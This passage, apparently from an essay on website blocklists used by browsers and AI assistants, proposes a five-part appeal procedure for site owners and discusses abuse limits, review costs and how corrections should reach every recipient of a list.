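Since the law requires so little for most blocks, operators have to provide an appeal voluntarily. A workable procedure has five parts.

1. **A public lookup.** Anyone should be able to enter an address and see whether the operator blocks it, since when, and whether the block covers one page, a subdomain, a domain or a network address. An assistant's lookup should include its own checks as well as Safe Browsing.
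2. **A reason code.** The result should give the suspected problem, such as phishing, malware, hidden instructions or an unverified address. It should also name any outside list that supplied the verdict.
3. **An appeal without an account.** The owner should be able to prove control of the site with a file or a domain record, without joining another service. If a registry has suspended the domain, the registrar can confirm who owns it.
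4. **A deadline.** The operator should decide most appeals within a day, which is the time web.dev gives for phishing reviews.
5. **A correction passed on.** The operator should send removals to everyone who receives its list, as fast as it sends new entries.

Brennan, who has worked on preventing spam and fraud, points out that operators keep their methods secret because attackers would use the details to avoid detection. A broad reason code such as "phishing" avoids most of this problem, because an attacker can already find out whether Chrome blocks a page by opening it and learns little more from the code. The operator can keep the exact signals secret and show sample addresses only to someone who has proved control of the site.

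Reviewers still have to inspect a site after its owner proves control of it, since a phisher can do the same for a phishing site. The operator can limit abuse by allowing only one open appeal per domain and making people wait longer to appeal again after a confirmed false claim. It should impose a long bar only if reviewers have confirmed real harm more than once, so that repeated false positives don't count against the owner.

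The cost of reviewing appeals depends on their number. The security vendor that Liu and colleagues studied received 123,491 complaints in six years, or about 56 a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 14 hours a day, the work of two or three full-time reviewers. A browser or an assistant with a billion users could receive many more, especially once the appeal procedure is easy to find. But judging by the vendor's figures, even a company whose filter is used by 65,000 organizations can probably afford to have a person read every complaint.

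If the operator misses the deadline for deciding an appeal, it should not unblock the site automatically, because attackers could then flood the system with appeals and wait. It should pass the case to a senior reviewer. If the original evidence was weak, the operator can let assistants read the page without acting on it in the meantime.

The last step needs a record of where each verdict went. Every entry should carry an identifier and the name of the company that made the decision, so that others can delete their copies and don't mistake them for independent evidence. Recipients should also stop using entries they haven't refreshed recently, as Google's 30-minute rule requires. If the operator told people that the bakery was dangerous, it should send the correction to all of them it can still reach.
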